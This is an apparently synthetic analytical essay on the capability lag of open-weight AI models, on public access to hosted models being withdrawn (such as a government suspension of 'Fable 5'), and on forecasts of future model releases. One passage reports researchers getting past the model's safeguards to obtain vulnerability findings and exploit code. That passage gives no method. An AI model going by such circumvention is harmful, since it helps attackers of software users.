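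Epoch AI considers computing power the most important factor. It argues that hiring and published ideas help leaders as well as followers, and that distillation isn't enough to overcome a tenfold disadvantage in computing power. On this view, the lag would grow in most subjects if American data centres expanded faster than Chinese ones, and shrink if open-weight developers got more chips, even without any new training method.

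Some recent evidence suggests that computing power doesn't fully explain the gaps. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, quoted by Lambert, says that Google DeepMind, Meta and the developer of Grok have regularly fallen behind Chinese laboratories despite spending more. He puts more weight on talent. Amazon's Ergo also scores below a model from the much smaller Moonshot. Computing power seems necessary to lead the field, since none of the poorer laboratories has held the overall lead, but it clearly isn't sufficient.

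Lambert's account fits the late-2026 results best, because the lag differs so much between programming and other work. This doesn't rule out Epoch's account, since using reinforcement learning to cover many specialised fields takes a lot of computing power as well as data.

### A constant lag can mean a growing capability gap

The capability gap is the frontier's speed multiplied by the lag, so a constant six-month lag means a wider gap whenever the frontier speeds up. Epoch AI estimates progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index at 6 points a year for models without reasoning and 14 for the frontier since reasoning models arrived in September 2024. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) estimates that Anthropic's best models were gaining 25 points a year if Mythos Preview is included.

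| Speed of the frontier | Capability gap at a six-month lag | How much longer the leader's tasks are |
|---|---|---|
| 6 points a year | 3 points | 1.5 times |
| 14 points a year | 7 points | 2.6 times |
| 25 points a year | 12.5 points | 5.7 times |

In the last column, 5 points again equal one doubling of METR's time horizon. If that conversion still holds, open-weight models could go from handling tasks two-thirds as long as the leader's to tasks less than a fifth as long, even if the lag stays the same.

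The followers wouldn't have slowed down in this example. To stay six months behind a frontier that gains 25 points a year, they eventually have to gain 25 points a year too. If leaders increasingly use their best models to speed up their own research, as Epoch expects, followers would have to speed up similarly, or the lag would grow as well.

### Why a company sells a model or keeps it

Laboratories release models mainly to make money. The leading ones compete with each other and also have to stay ahead of open-weight models, because customers will switch once a cheaper model can do the same work.

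Testing delays every release. GPT-4 came out 218 days after its training ended, according to Cloutier and colleagues. They estimate 114 days for the step from Mythos to Fable, assuming that Anthropic finished training in mid-February 2026. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February, as scaling01 notes, 105 days before Fable 5 came out. Although this wait was shorter than GPT-4's, it left public models further behind because the frontier now moves faster. At 14 points a year, the frontier advances about 4.4 points in 114 days, compared with about 3.6 points in 218 days at 6 points a year.

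Serving cost is harder to judge from outside. Larger models need more chips for every answer, which leaves fewer for research. scaling01 suspects that Fable 5 is a smaller model distilled from Mythos Preview, which would let Anthropic sell much of Mythos Preview's capability at a lower cost. Anthropic hasn't confirmed this.

Safety concerns can delay or stop a release, as with GPT-6.1 Astra, though filters like Fable's sometimes let a company sell the model anyway.

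A company might also keep a model private to prevent distillation, in which rivals train their own models on its answers. This reason weakens if technical defences work, as OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested they could in Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026). Such defences also have drawbacks. CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial* reports that Anthropic has turned away significant revenue from distillers and that some legitimate developers had to change their software.

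A model's value as a private research tool may eventually matter more. A laboratory can use its best model internally while also selling it, so keeping the model private helps only by freeing up chips or denying rivals the tool. Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude to build training infrastructure and research new model designs, as well as to collect training data. Lambert believes OpenAI and Anthropic already focus mostly on internal uses, such as automating AI research, and on customers who spend billions.

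So far, the prospect of revenue has usually led laboratories to release their models within a few months. That could change if a model speeds up research so much that a laboratory earns more by using its chips to build a successor than by selling access to the model. The gap between released and unreleased models would then widen even if every safety problem were solved.

### The staged release of GPT-5.6

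In June 2026 the US government asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners before any wider release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* reports the request came from the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy, which were still working out how to test new models. A source said the government made the request because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. It was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

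Altman agreed, but he told employees that this was not OpenAI's preferred long-term approach and he hoped for a wider release a couple of weeks later. According to scaling01's dates, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July, so the public waited weeks rather than months. OpenAI still had a commercial interest in a wide release, and the government had asked for a delay but had not forbidden the sale.

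Critics mostly worried that American laboratories would have to slow down while their Chinese competitors would not. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* quotes David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warning that the country would abandon its pro-innovation strategy "at our peril". But a short delay does little to stop a laboratory from training its next model, and approved partners could use GPT-5.6 in the meantime. A long or unpredictable delay would do more damage, because it would reduce the revenue that pays for further training.

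Delays like this also affect comparisons with open-weight models. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July, a week after GPT-5.6 Sol's launch. If the government had held Sol back for another two weeks, Kimi K3 would have had one fewer strong public competitor at its announcement, although neither model would have been different. The lag before an open-weight model matched Sol would also have been two weeks shorter.

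## Can the public lose capability it already has?

The public can lose a hosted model overnight, and in June 2026 it lost the best one for 19 days. An open-weight model is much harder to take away, because nobody can recall the copies that people have downloaded. But most people need a hosting company to run the largest open-weight models, and those hosting services could be shut down.

### "The worst AI you will ever use"

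People usually state the belief that public AI never gets worse as a slogan. In a talk published by STVP (2024), Stanford's entrepreneurship programme, Altman called GPT-4 "the dumbest model any of you will ever, ever have to use again". Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who writes about using AI at work, made the belief a rule: "Assume this is the worst AI you will ever use."

Mollick meant this as planning advice. In an interview with Stanford Seed (2024), a programme for entrepreneurs in emerging markets, he complained that start-ups were betting on solutions to today's problems and adjusting too slowly to changes in the technology. He has also described four possible futures for AI, and he thinks the least likely is the one in which today's AI is the best we will ever get. According to NAB Amplify, he reasoned that even if nobody developed the core models further, people would spend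 another ten years making them work better with tools and in industry. That argument holds only if people can still use the present models.

Altman's claim was about the best model on offer, since he spoke of the one people will *have* to use. Mollick spoke of the one they *will* use, which can be a different model. He noticed this after OpenAI launched GPT-5 in 2025. People who asked "GPT-5" a question without paying to choose the version, or without knowing that they should, sometimes got the best AI available and sometimes "one of the worst", as Willison quotes him. The version could even change mid-conversation.

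### The argument and its premises

Let A(t) be the set of models that the public can use on date t, and let C<sub>m</sub> be the capability of model *m*. The best capability available to the public is then

P(t) = the maximum of C<sub>m</sub> over all models *m* in A(t).

If companies only ever add models to the public set, every model available today will still be available next year, so the maximum capability can't fall. The next section covers whether it will rise.

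Removing a public model lowers P(t) only if that model was the best one, and then only by its lead over the next best. If the public has three models that score 150, 157 and 160, losing the lowest-scoring model leaves P(t) at 160, while losing the highest-scoring one lowers it to 157.

But an overall score can hide losses on particular tasks. The same formula works for one person doing one kind of work if C<sub>m</sub> is the capability that person actually gets from model *m* on that work. For example, if Anthropic withdrew Opus 5, the overall maximum would stay the same, but security engineers who use it because Fable's filters block their requests would be worse off.

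The formula guarantees that public capability won't fall only if the models stay in the set. For a model to stay, a copy has to survive, someone has to be able to afford to run it, and the law and the provider have to allow the work people want to do. The guarantee also requires the tasks to stay the same, since an unchanged model could become less useful if they changed.

### Do copies of open weights survive?

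Once a model's weights are released, nobody can recall every copy, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Hosting sites can take the model down, which stops many casual users, but a determined person can still get it from someone who stored it or uploaded it elsewhere. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that a model's risks spread "internationally and irreversibly" once its weights are out. The developer can then neither see nor influence what people do with their copies, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026).

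The clearest precedent is the removal of Stable Diffusion 1.5, a model that generates images from text. The company Runway took it off Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, on 29 August 2024. Stanford researchers had identified it as the most popular model for generating explicit imagery, and it could produce child sexual abuse material. Runway called the removal a "planned deprecation" of research models it no longer maintained, according to The Star's *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* (2024).

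The removal had little lasting effect. IEEE Spectrum found that the model was still on Civitai, another sharing site, along with hundreds of models derived from it. By May 2025 it was again one of the two most popular Stable Diffusion variants on Hugging Face, presumably because someone else had uploaded a copy. The two variants together had 5 million downloads a month, according to *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025). *The ATOM Report* (2026) points out that automated software often downloads the same model repeatedly, so download counts can overstate the number of users. But they also miss people who still use a copy they saved earlier.

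Users sometimes organise to save models before a site deletes them. When Civitai announced that it would ban models made to depict real people, hundreds of users joined a Discord channel to find the models and upload them to Hugging Face, 404 Media reported.

People also copy models when nobody is threatening to remove them. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found that other people had repackaged each original model in its sample 2.4 times on average, mostly by compressing it to run on cheaper hardware. Deleting the original repository therefore doesn't remove the model from public access. But the copying was uneven. Other people had made roughly 1,800 compressed copies of 192 models from a single producer, huihui-ai, so some other models presumably had few copies or none and could still become unavailable if their developers deleted them.

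The largest language models are much bigger than the image models in these examples, but copying them is still practical. Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes of weights would fit on a single 2-terabyte drive and take about 35 hours to download at 100 megabits per second. At least one copy of any leading open-weight model will almost certainly survive.

### Who could still run them?

Running a large open-weight model takes data-centre hardware, so a person who has downloaded the weights still has to rent that hardware. Hosting companies will offer the model for as long as enough customers pay. They may drop it when a better open-weight model comes out, but that doesn't lower the best capability available to the public.

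The public is less likely to lose access to small models. In November 2026 Willison wrote about running Qwen 3.8 27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, on his laptop. He could keep using it even if every hosting company closed.

A model also needs software that can load it. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* notes that a model without a compressed version is in practice not available to application developers on a large scale, even if its weights are on Hugging Face. Volunteers usually make compressed versions of popular models, and anyone who has a copy of an old model can also keep the software that runs it.

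Governments could make using a model illegal. In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but recommended building the capacity to monitor them and to act, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). That conclusion may not last, because open-weight models have since become much better at hacking. Some politicians have already proposed narrower bans. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, wanted to stop government agencies from using DeepSeek, according to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*.

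A ban could take an open-weight model away from the general public while the people a government most wants to stop keep it. Most companies would stop using the model, and so would most individuals who depend on a hosting company, because the government could order the host to remove it. A criminal with a copy and enough hardware could keep running it.

### What happens to a fixed model as the world changes?

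An old model's score on an old test does not change with time. But the model gradually loses some of its usefulness, though rarely all of it, because its training data does not cover later events. For example, it may write a program that uses a version of a software library that no longer works. Its owner can partly fix this by giving it a search tool or current documents, or by fine-tuning it on newer data.

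Ageing matters more when people are defending against the model. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes how Anthropic gave infrastructure companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could patch flaws in their own software. Once they have patched a flaw, an attacker with an equally capable model can't exploit it. A 2026 model might therefore complete just as many attacks on 2026 software as before, but far fewer on 2028 software. It would still be dangerous to the many people who never install the patches.

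As Mollick pointed out, a fixed model can do more once somebody builds better software for giving it files, checking its work or letting it try again. For ordinary work, these gains may well outweigh the effects of the model's ageing for some years, though nobody seems to have measured the two together.

Owners of open weights also keep their present freedom to use them. A developer can't make them install an update, so it can't fix faults in their copies or add stricter filters.

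### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Customers of a hosted model lack this protection. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted partners. Three days later, the US government ordered it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order.

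The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. US export rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, even if nothing crosses a border. The order didn't require Anthropic to cut off Americans, but the company had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Customers with Fable 5 | Customers with Mythos 5 |
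|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models | The public worldwide | A few trusted partners |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department issues its order | None | None |
| 26 June | The government approves a partial return | None | Some US organisations |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department withdraws the controls | None | Some US organisations |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 on its own services | The public worldwide | Some US organisations, with wider access under discussion |

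The dispute was about a way round Fable's safeguards. Amazon researchers had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that every model Anthropic tested could reproduce that demonstration, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this finding, but if it is right, the public lost Fable's general abilities for 19 days under the order, while the ability that worried the government remained available for download.

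Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, remained available, as did its competitors' models. The best public model on 20 June was therefore roughly as capable as the best on 8 June, but less capable than Fable, which had been available on 11 June. The damage was probably modest because customers had had only three days to start relying on Fable. The same order against a model that companies had built into their products for a year would do much more harm.

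*Fable's Return and Fallout* describes this as the first time a government caused general access to a model to be suspended. According to DW, the Commerce Department lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks and to cooperate with the government. Nothing in the settlement prevents the government from issuing another order, so access could be suspended again.

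The suspension also overlapped with the government's request to limit GPT-5.6, which Axios reported in late June. For a few days, then, two leading American laboratories were holding back their strongest models at the government's behest. The formula assumes the public falls back on the next best model, but that model may belong to a company subject to the same government.

### What customers got back

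The restored Fable 5 was more restricted. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, and it acknowledged that the filter would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Opus 4.8 answered those requests instead. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users complained within days that coding was more restricted and that the model would not answer basic biology questions. These complaints are not measurements, but the ones about coding fit what Anthropic had said about the filter.

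Tightening such safeguards reduces the capability available to the public, even when no model is withdrawn. Safeguards can also be loosened again. Anthropic's system still sends exchanges with the later Opus 5 to Opus 4.8 when it flags them as cybersecurity risks, but it does so less often than it did with Fable 5, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*.

Developers don't always announce such changes. The first Fable, for example, had a hidden restriction on building rival models. A user who gets a worse answer usually can't tell whether the provider changed the model, a filter or the routing between models, or whether the answer was worse by chance. Somebody therefore has to retest hosted services from time to time, which a later section discusses.

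### Retired models

Companies also withdraw hosted models for ordinary business reasons. An old model occupies chips that could run a newer one, and each extra version needs maintenance. These retirements rarely lower the best overall capability available to the public, because companies normally release a better model first.

Retiring a model can still take away the best one for a particular purpose. A company may have spent months adjusting its instructions to that model's behavior, or a customer may prefer the way it writes. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying users within days because so many of them objected. They wanted the older model even though the new one scored higher on most tests.

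Runway says it retired Stable Diffusion 1.5, but people kept using the model because its weights were open. If Runway had kept the weights private and only sold access, retiring the model would have ended public use.

### Could the products get worse as the technology improves?

Rock argues in *Are LLMs the Best That They Will Ever Be?* that LLMs may now be at their best, contrary to the popular saying that they are the worst they will ever be. He thinks the technology will probably improve but the products may not, because nobody has worked out how to make chatbots profitable. Investors will eventually want their money back, and advertising is one obvious way to provide it.

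He gives the example of asking ChatGPT for a candle that smelled somewhere between a pine forest and an old bookshop. It gave him five good suggestions, and he bought one. He thinks Amazon's search would have been hopeless at this, partly because Amazon makes money when customers take longer to find what they want. They click 14 times on average before they buy, and each click is another chance to show them an advertisement. Rock and his colleagues found that the sponsored results people click on most are often 17% more expensive than the ordinary ones and a third less relevant. A chatbot company under the same pressure could start to recommend whatever pays it best.

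Rock also thinks the chatbots' sources will get worse. ChatGPT could recommend a good candle because real customers had discussed candles honestly online. Sellers now flood forums and review sites with AI-generated praise, and a chatbot that searches the web will pass it on.

Rock's figures come from online shops and social networks, and his own experience with ChatGPT was excellent, so none of this is evidence that chatbots have already got worse. His argument is most convincing for tasks where the company profits from a worse answer and the user can't easily tell, such as product recommendations. It is much weaker for programming, where customers pay for results and can run the code to see whether it works. He also cites Amazon, which credits its shopping assistant with $10 billion in extra sales and says that customers who use it are 60% more likely to buy something. Some of those customers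 had probably already decided to buy, but the figures suggest that a more helpful product can also be more profitable.

The obvious reply to Rock is that dissatisfied users can switch. For example, Anthropic had planned to take Fable 5 out of its subscriptions and charge for it by use, but from 20 July 2026 it included the model in its more expensive plans, for up to half of a customer's usage limits. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, attributed this to competition from GPT-5.6 Sol and perhaps, to a lesser extent, from Kimi K3. Subscribers to the cheaper Pro plan still had to buy credits, though they received a one-time $100 credit, so competition protected the customers who paid most.

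People also move to open-weight models when these are good enough. Axios reported in June that use of Chinese open models had surged on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, mainly because developers wanted to save money.

Switching only helps users who notice that something is wrong and have a better alternative. A slightly biased recommendation is hard to notice, and every company that sells advertising has the same reason to give one. Open weights are a partial solution, because no one can add advertisements to a model already on your computer. But if that model searches the web for a product, it will find the same fake reviews that other models do.

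### How much could the public lose?

Scores from early December 2026 give a rough limit on how much capability the public could lose. If every closed model had disappeared on 3 December, the best public model would have been Kimi K3.1 Pro, 31 points below Fable 5.2 on the Progress Index. Public closed models first reached Kimi's level on 1 September, so the public would have lost about three months of progress. The loss would have been larger for work that resembles the private benchmarks, on which open-weight models have trailed by 8 to 10 months.

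The public could lose more than that if hosting companies also had to stop offering the large open-weight models. Most people would then have only the models their own computers can run, which Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 were up to a year behind the frontier. Even this unlikely combination of events would leave people with far better models than they had in 2024, when Altman and Mollick made their remarks.

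The public can lose access to any one hosted model, as Fable 5's customers did after three days. Competitors usually replace the lost capability within a year, but they can't be relied on to do so within a week. Capability is most secure for people who have a model's weights and the hardware to run it, provided that their tasks don't change. Few people have hardware for the strongest open-weight models, so the capability that is safest from withdrawal is some way below the best that the public can use today.

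## Will public models keep improving?

Public models will probably be noticeably better in December 2027 than they are now, but the previous section's argument doesn't show this. If nobody withdraws a model, the best score among public models can't fall, but it could stay the same for ten years. It rises only if somebody trains a better model and lets the public use it. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic put off some of that work.

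### The recent trend

Epoch AI estimates that the frontier on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has risen by about 14 to 15 points a year since 2024. The scores of individual released models give a similar rate, about 16 points. If 5 points still equal one doubling of METR's time horizon, 15 points a year means models can handle tasks eight times as long as they could a year earlier (2<sup>15/5</sup> = 8).

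The rise has been uneven, with a pause of more than three months in the second half of 2025, so a few months without a better model are weak evidence that the trend has ended.

OpenAI published new evidence about the trend on 22 November. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that measuring how well models predict text is a good way to follow AI progress. A model reads text that its developer kept out of training, and at each step gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is e to the power of the loss, so both numbers fall as predictions improve.

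Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists some of OpenAI's figures. The last column below converts each loss into a typical probability for the correct token (e<sup>−loss</sup>), assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Model | Loss | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| A later model that began to solve long-standing mathematics problems | 0.76 | 47% |
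| Range in which Pachocki expects further new abilities | 0.68–0.70 | About 50% |

These seemingly small differences came with substantial new abilities. Pachocki says nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which level, and OpenAI doesn't know what to expect in the next range.

The figures also help explain past progress. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress in that time came almost entirely from training after pretraining and from longer reasoning, which the loss doesn't measure. The loss fell steeply from GPT-5.3 onwards, and it is lower again for an internal model that OpenAI hasn't released. These results give two reasons to expect further improvement. Better pretraining now adds to the gains from reasoning, and public models could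 improve for a while even if all training stopped today, because stronger unreleased models already exist.

The steep fall may not be entirely real. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suspects that the way OpenAI measured the loss produced the curve's shape. thezvi doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits to having little held-out data and may not have corrected for a change in how its models split text into tokens.

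In a 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, *Toby Ord on graphs AI companies would prefer you didn't (fully) understand*, Ord gave a broader reason for doubt. Halving a model's remaining prediction error takes about a million times as much computing power. If error falls as a power of computing power, with an exponent of about 0.05 (log 2 ÷ log 1,000,000), ten times as much computing power removes only about 11% of the error. Ord cited reports that GPT-4.5, which used ten times as much computing power as GPT-4, had disappointed OpenAI.

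Nobody can keep multiplying computing power by a million, so the trend also needs better methods, and researchers have kept finding them. Reasoning models appeared just as Ord thought pretraining had stalled, and OpenAI attributes its steep progress in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power. Pachocki thinks AI-driven research could produce a rapid series of pretraining advances "as soon as 2027". That is a guess by somebody whose company would profit from it, but the trend needs far fewer advances than that to continue for another year.

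### The forecast for 3 December

The lag is harder to extrapolate than capability itself. In June 2026, Jamie Dborin of Doubleword fitted a straight line to a popular chart of the open-weight lag on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The lag had been shrinking since about the summer of 2024, and the line reached zero around 3 December 2026. He then repeated the calculation for 18 benchmarks and found that their average lag had stayed just under five months for the whole period, so he doubted that the first trend would continue.

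He was right to doubt it, since Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on 3 December. That figure comes from the Progress Index, so it isn't an exact test of the forecast, but Kimi was also behind on an older version of the Intelligence Index, where it ranked only about fourth. The flat average was also off, by almost two months, though it was closer than zero. A forecast of the average lag needn't match the lag on one day, especially a day only a month after a strong open-weight release.

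The single line went wrong mainly because of programming. On the coding index, open-weight models had gone from 15 months behind to a month or two. On most of the other tests, they had fallen slightly further behind. If the lag shrinks by 13 months on one test out of 18 and grows by about 0.8 months on each of the other 17, the average stays the same. Rapid progress in coding therefore looked like general progress in the combined index. By June the coding lag could shrink almost no further, so the line could have continued only if open-weight models had started to catch up on other work.

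The date was also sensitive to the estimates used. By yaroslavvb's count, which uses the same index, DeepSeek-V3 was 9.8 months behind in December 2024 and GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind in June 2026. A line through those two points reaches a gap of zero in spring 2027, about four months later than Dborin's line.

Followers can shorten the lag by copying methods and training on a stronger model's answers. To eliminate it, they would have to make the same advances as the leading closed developers, independently and at the same time.

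### Four cases

The future of public models depends on which developers keep training new models and which keep releasing them. To compare the possibilities with a simplified example, suppose capability has been rising by 1 point a month, slightly slower than the real trend. The best unreleased model scores 164, the best hosted closed model 160 and the best open-weight model 154. Hosted closed models are then four months behind unreleased ones, and open-weight models are another six months behind.

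The table shows the position a year later, assuming that open-weight developers' progress slows to half a point a month once they have no stronger public model to learn from.

| Case | Best hosted closed model | Best open-weight model | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position | 160 | 154 | 6 months |
| Releases continue | 172 | 166 | 6 months |
| Closed laboratories keep new models internal | 160 | 163 | None, since open-weight models lead |
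| Frontier training slows to half speed | 168 | 165 | 6 months |
| Leading closed laboratories stop training | 164 | 165 | None, since open-weight models lead |
| The leading open-weight developer stops publishing weights | 172 | 163 | 9 months |
| All open-weight developers stop publishing weights | 172 | 154 | 18 months |

### Releases continue

If laboratories keep training and selling models as they do now, hosted and open-weight models both gain 12 points, and the lag stays at six months. This is the most likely case for 2027, because laboratories need the revenue and lose customers when a competitor has a better model.

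They also say they intend to keep building. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman and Brockman published on 30 November, proposes limits but calls it imperative to continue building smarter AI. The same day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. But these statements are about building models, which a company can do without selling them.

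### Closed laboratories keep new models internal

In this case, hosted closed models stay at 160 while unreleased ones rise to 176. Open-weight models keep improving, match the hosted ones after six months, and then become the best public models. The best model available to the public therefore doesn't improve for those six months, and gains only 3 points over the year.

The lag is a poor guide here. After three months, the best open-weight model scores 157, which hosted closed models first reached three months before the start, so the lag is still six months. It stays at six months until the open-weight model passes 160, after which there is no lag to measure. The capability gap shows the change much earlier because it shrinks by a point every month. Meanwhile, open-weight models go from ten months behind unreleased models to thirteen.

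This has already partly begun. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, a CNN report, says Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* describes a narrower decision to hold back some frontier models until Anthropic can detect and prevent misuse more reliably. In either case, the public keeps Claude Fable 5.2, which came out three weeks earlier.

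Companies seem likely to delay releases by a few months again. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter, recalls that Anthropic held its Mythos model back from February to June. Amodei later wrote that the company had probably lost much of a several-month lead as a result. Companies are much less likely to withhold models permanently, because every leading laboratory would have to do the same. If one company released its model, it would win the others' customers and immediately raise the best public score. The pressure to release would also grow over time, because by the sixth month in the example, customers could download a model as good as anything the closed laboratories were selling.

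### Frontier training slows or stops

A halt in training takes time to affect the public. If the leading closed laboratories stop training but keep releasing the models they already have, hosted models improve for another four months, until they reach 164. Open-weight models take ten months to reach the same level, as their developers continue copying advances they haven't yet matched. If those developers can then make progress of their own, their models take the lead, even over unreleased models.

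A slowdown at the frontier reaches public models in the same way. If frontier progress halves in speed, hosted models slow down after four months and open-weight models after ten. In the meantime, the capability gap shrinks from 6 points to 3, even though open-weight developers have done nothing new.

OpenAI paused some model work in August 2026 because of risks it had found in Astra. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reported then that both leading laboratories were slowing some releases or offering models to selected partners first, though "neither is stopping." In September, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models to work on safety and security, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

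Anthropic then postponed pretraining its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is moving more than 100 technical employees to projects that include alignment work. Smaller-scale research continues, and Anthropic may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

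At 15 ECI points a year, six weeks of progress is about 1.7 points. Even if the whole delay reaches customers, they will get the next model six weeks later and won't notice before its original due date. The effect could be smaller, since a company can use the extra weeks to improve its plans for the training run.

The newsletter Tech Trenches doubts that outsiders can learn much from the announcement, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check when training starts. It still believes that the schedule slipped. Anthropic's share prospectus, filed on 26 October, had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month", and false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk. So the delay is probably real, but Anthropic decides how long it lasts.

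Binding rules could slow the frontier more. Amodei wants to require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones. That is longer than the average 51 days between leading closed releases in the latest era that Cloutier and colleagues studied. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait itself, with an exemption for safety work.

Pachocki goes further. He wants developers to agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. One possible milestone is a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning to see what it is doing. Once developers had met the conditions for the first limit, they could pass it and move on to the next. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI backs common AI development limits with ‘perplexity’ as key safety metric* reports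 that Altman backs the plan.

Companies would first have to agree on how to measure perplexity. Davidmanheim (2026) objects in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 104. If one splits the passage into 130 tokens, its loss is 0.80 per token. If the other splits it into 160, its loss is 0.65. A limit of 0.70 per token would stop the second developer but let the first continue. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would remove this distortion, but companies also use different test data.

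A limit on perplexity alone might not stop public models from improving. According to Mint's *What is perplexity metric*, Pachocki acknowledges that reasoning makes a model much more capable without lowering its perplexity. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, OpenAI's models gained about 24 ECI points while their loss barely changed. To limit capability, the "other measurements" in the agreement would have to cover reasoning.

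The biggest obstacle to a long halt is that not everyone would take part. OpenAI cites the competitive disadvantage from its September pause as a reason for common standards. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, but thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. In the example above, closed laboratories that stopped on their own would lose the overall lead after ten months.

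A complete stop in 2027 therefore looks unlikely without an agreement that includes China. More delays of weeks or a few months look likely, but progress can still be rapid. Amodei (2026) first called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, where he wrote that "Progress will still seem fast". He was asking laboratories to slow down from a pace he thought had increased sharply since the summer.

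### Open-weight developers stop publishing weights

If the leading open-weight developer stops publishing, hosted models are unaffected, and the next open-weight record has to come from the next-best publisher. Suppose that publisher is three months further behind, roughly the difference between Moonshot and Amazon on 3 December. The record stays at 154 for three months while the publisher catches up with the leader's last open-weight model, then rises again, with a lag of nine months instead of six. If every developer stops publishing open-weight models, the record stays at 154 and the lag grows by a month every month.

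Developers do change their minds about releasing weights. The 2025 post *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027”* described Meta as "extremely ideologically committed" to open releases, but Meta has since kept its Muse Spark models closed. Z.ai still publishes weights, but it held back those of GLM-5.3 for two weeks after announcing the model. That delay adds only half a month to the lag, while a three-month delay would add as much as losing the leading publisher does in the example.

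The same 2025 post quotes an earlier prediction by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote the essay *Situational Awareness*, that the gap between open and closed models would grow much wider because leading laboratories had stopped publishing their methods. This hasn't happened on overall scores. Open-weight models trailed by an average of four to six months in early 2026 and by about three months on 3 December. But the prediction could still come true for a different reason. In the discussion below the post, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, said it was "not at all guaranteed" that anyone would publish an open-weight equivalent of a very powerful model a year later, given the obvious risks.

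At least one leading developer may well stop publishing its best weights within a year or so. All of them stopping is much less likely, because they work in different countries and have different commercial reasons to publish. But a serious attack using an open-weight model, or a new law, could change several companies' policies at once.

Even then, developers that keep their weights private could still sell access to new models, so the public would mainly lose the freedom to run and alter them. Public models would stop improving altogether only if closed laboratories and open-weight developers all stopped releasing better ones, or if training stopped for long enough to exhaust the supply of unreleased models.

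### Who can afford the improvements?

The best public model can improve while many people's access gets worse. Ord argued in 2025 that a period of unusual equality had just ended, in which anyone could use the world's leading AI system for $20 a month. Developers then began to get better results by having models think for longer, which makes each answer cost more. OpenAI introduced a subscription at ten times the price, and Ord expected more tiers like it.

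He thought the effect on further progress would depend on how many customers would pay for a more expensive service. For example, 1,000 people paying $20 a month bring in $20,000. If a fifth of them would pay $200 for a better service, that tier brings in $40,000 and helps fund the next model. If only a twentieth would, it brings in $10,000, and each more expensive tier may earn less than the one below it.

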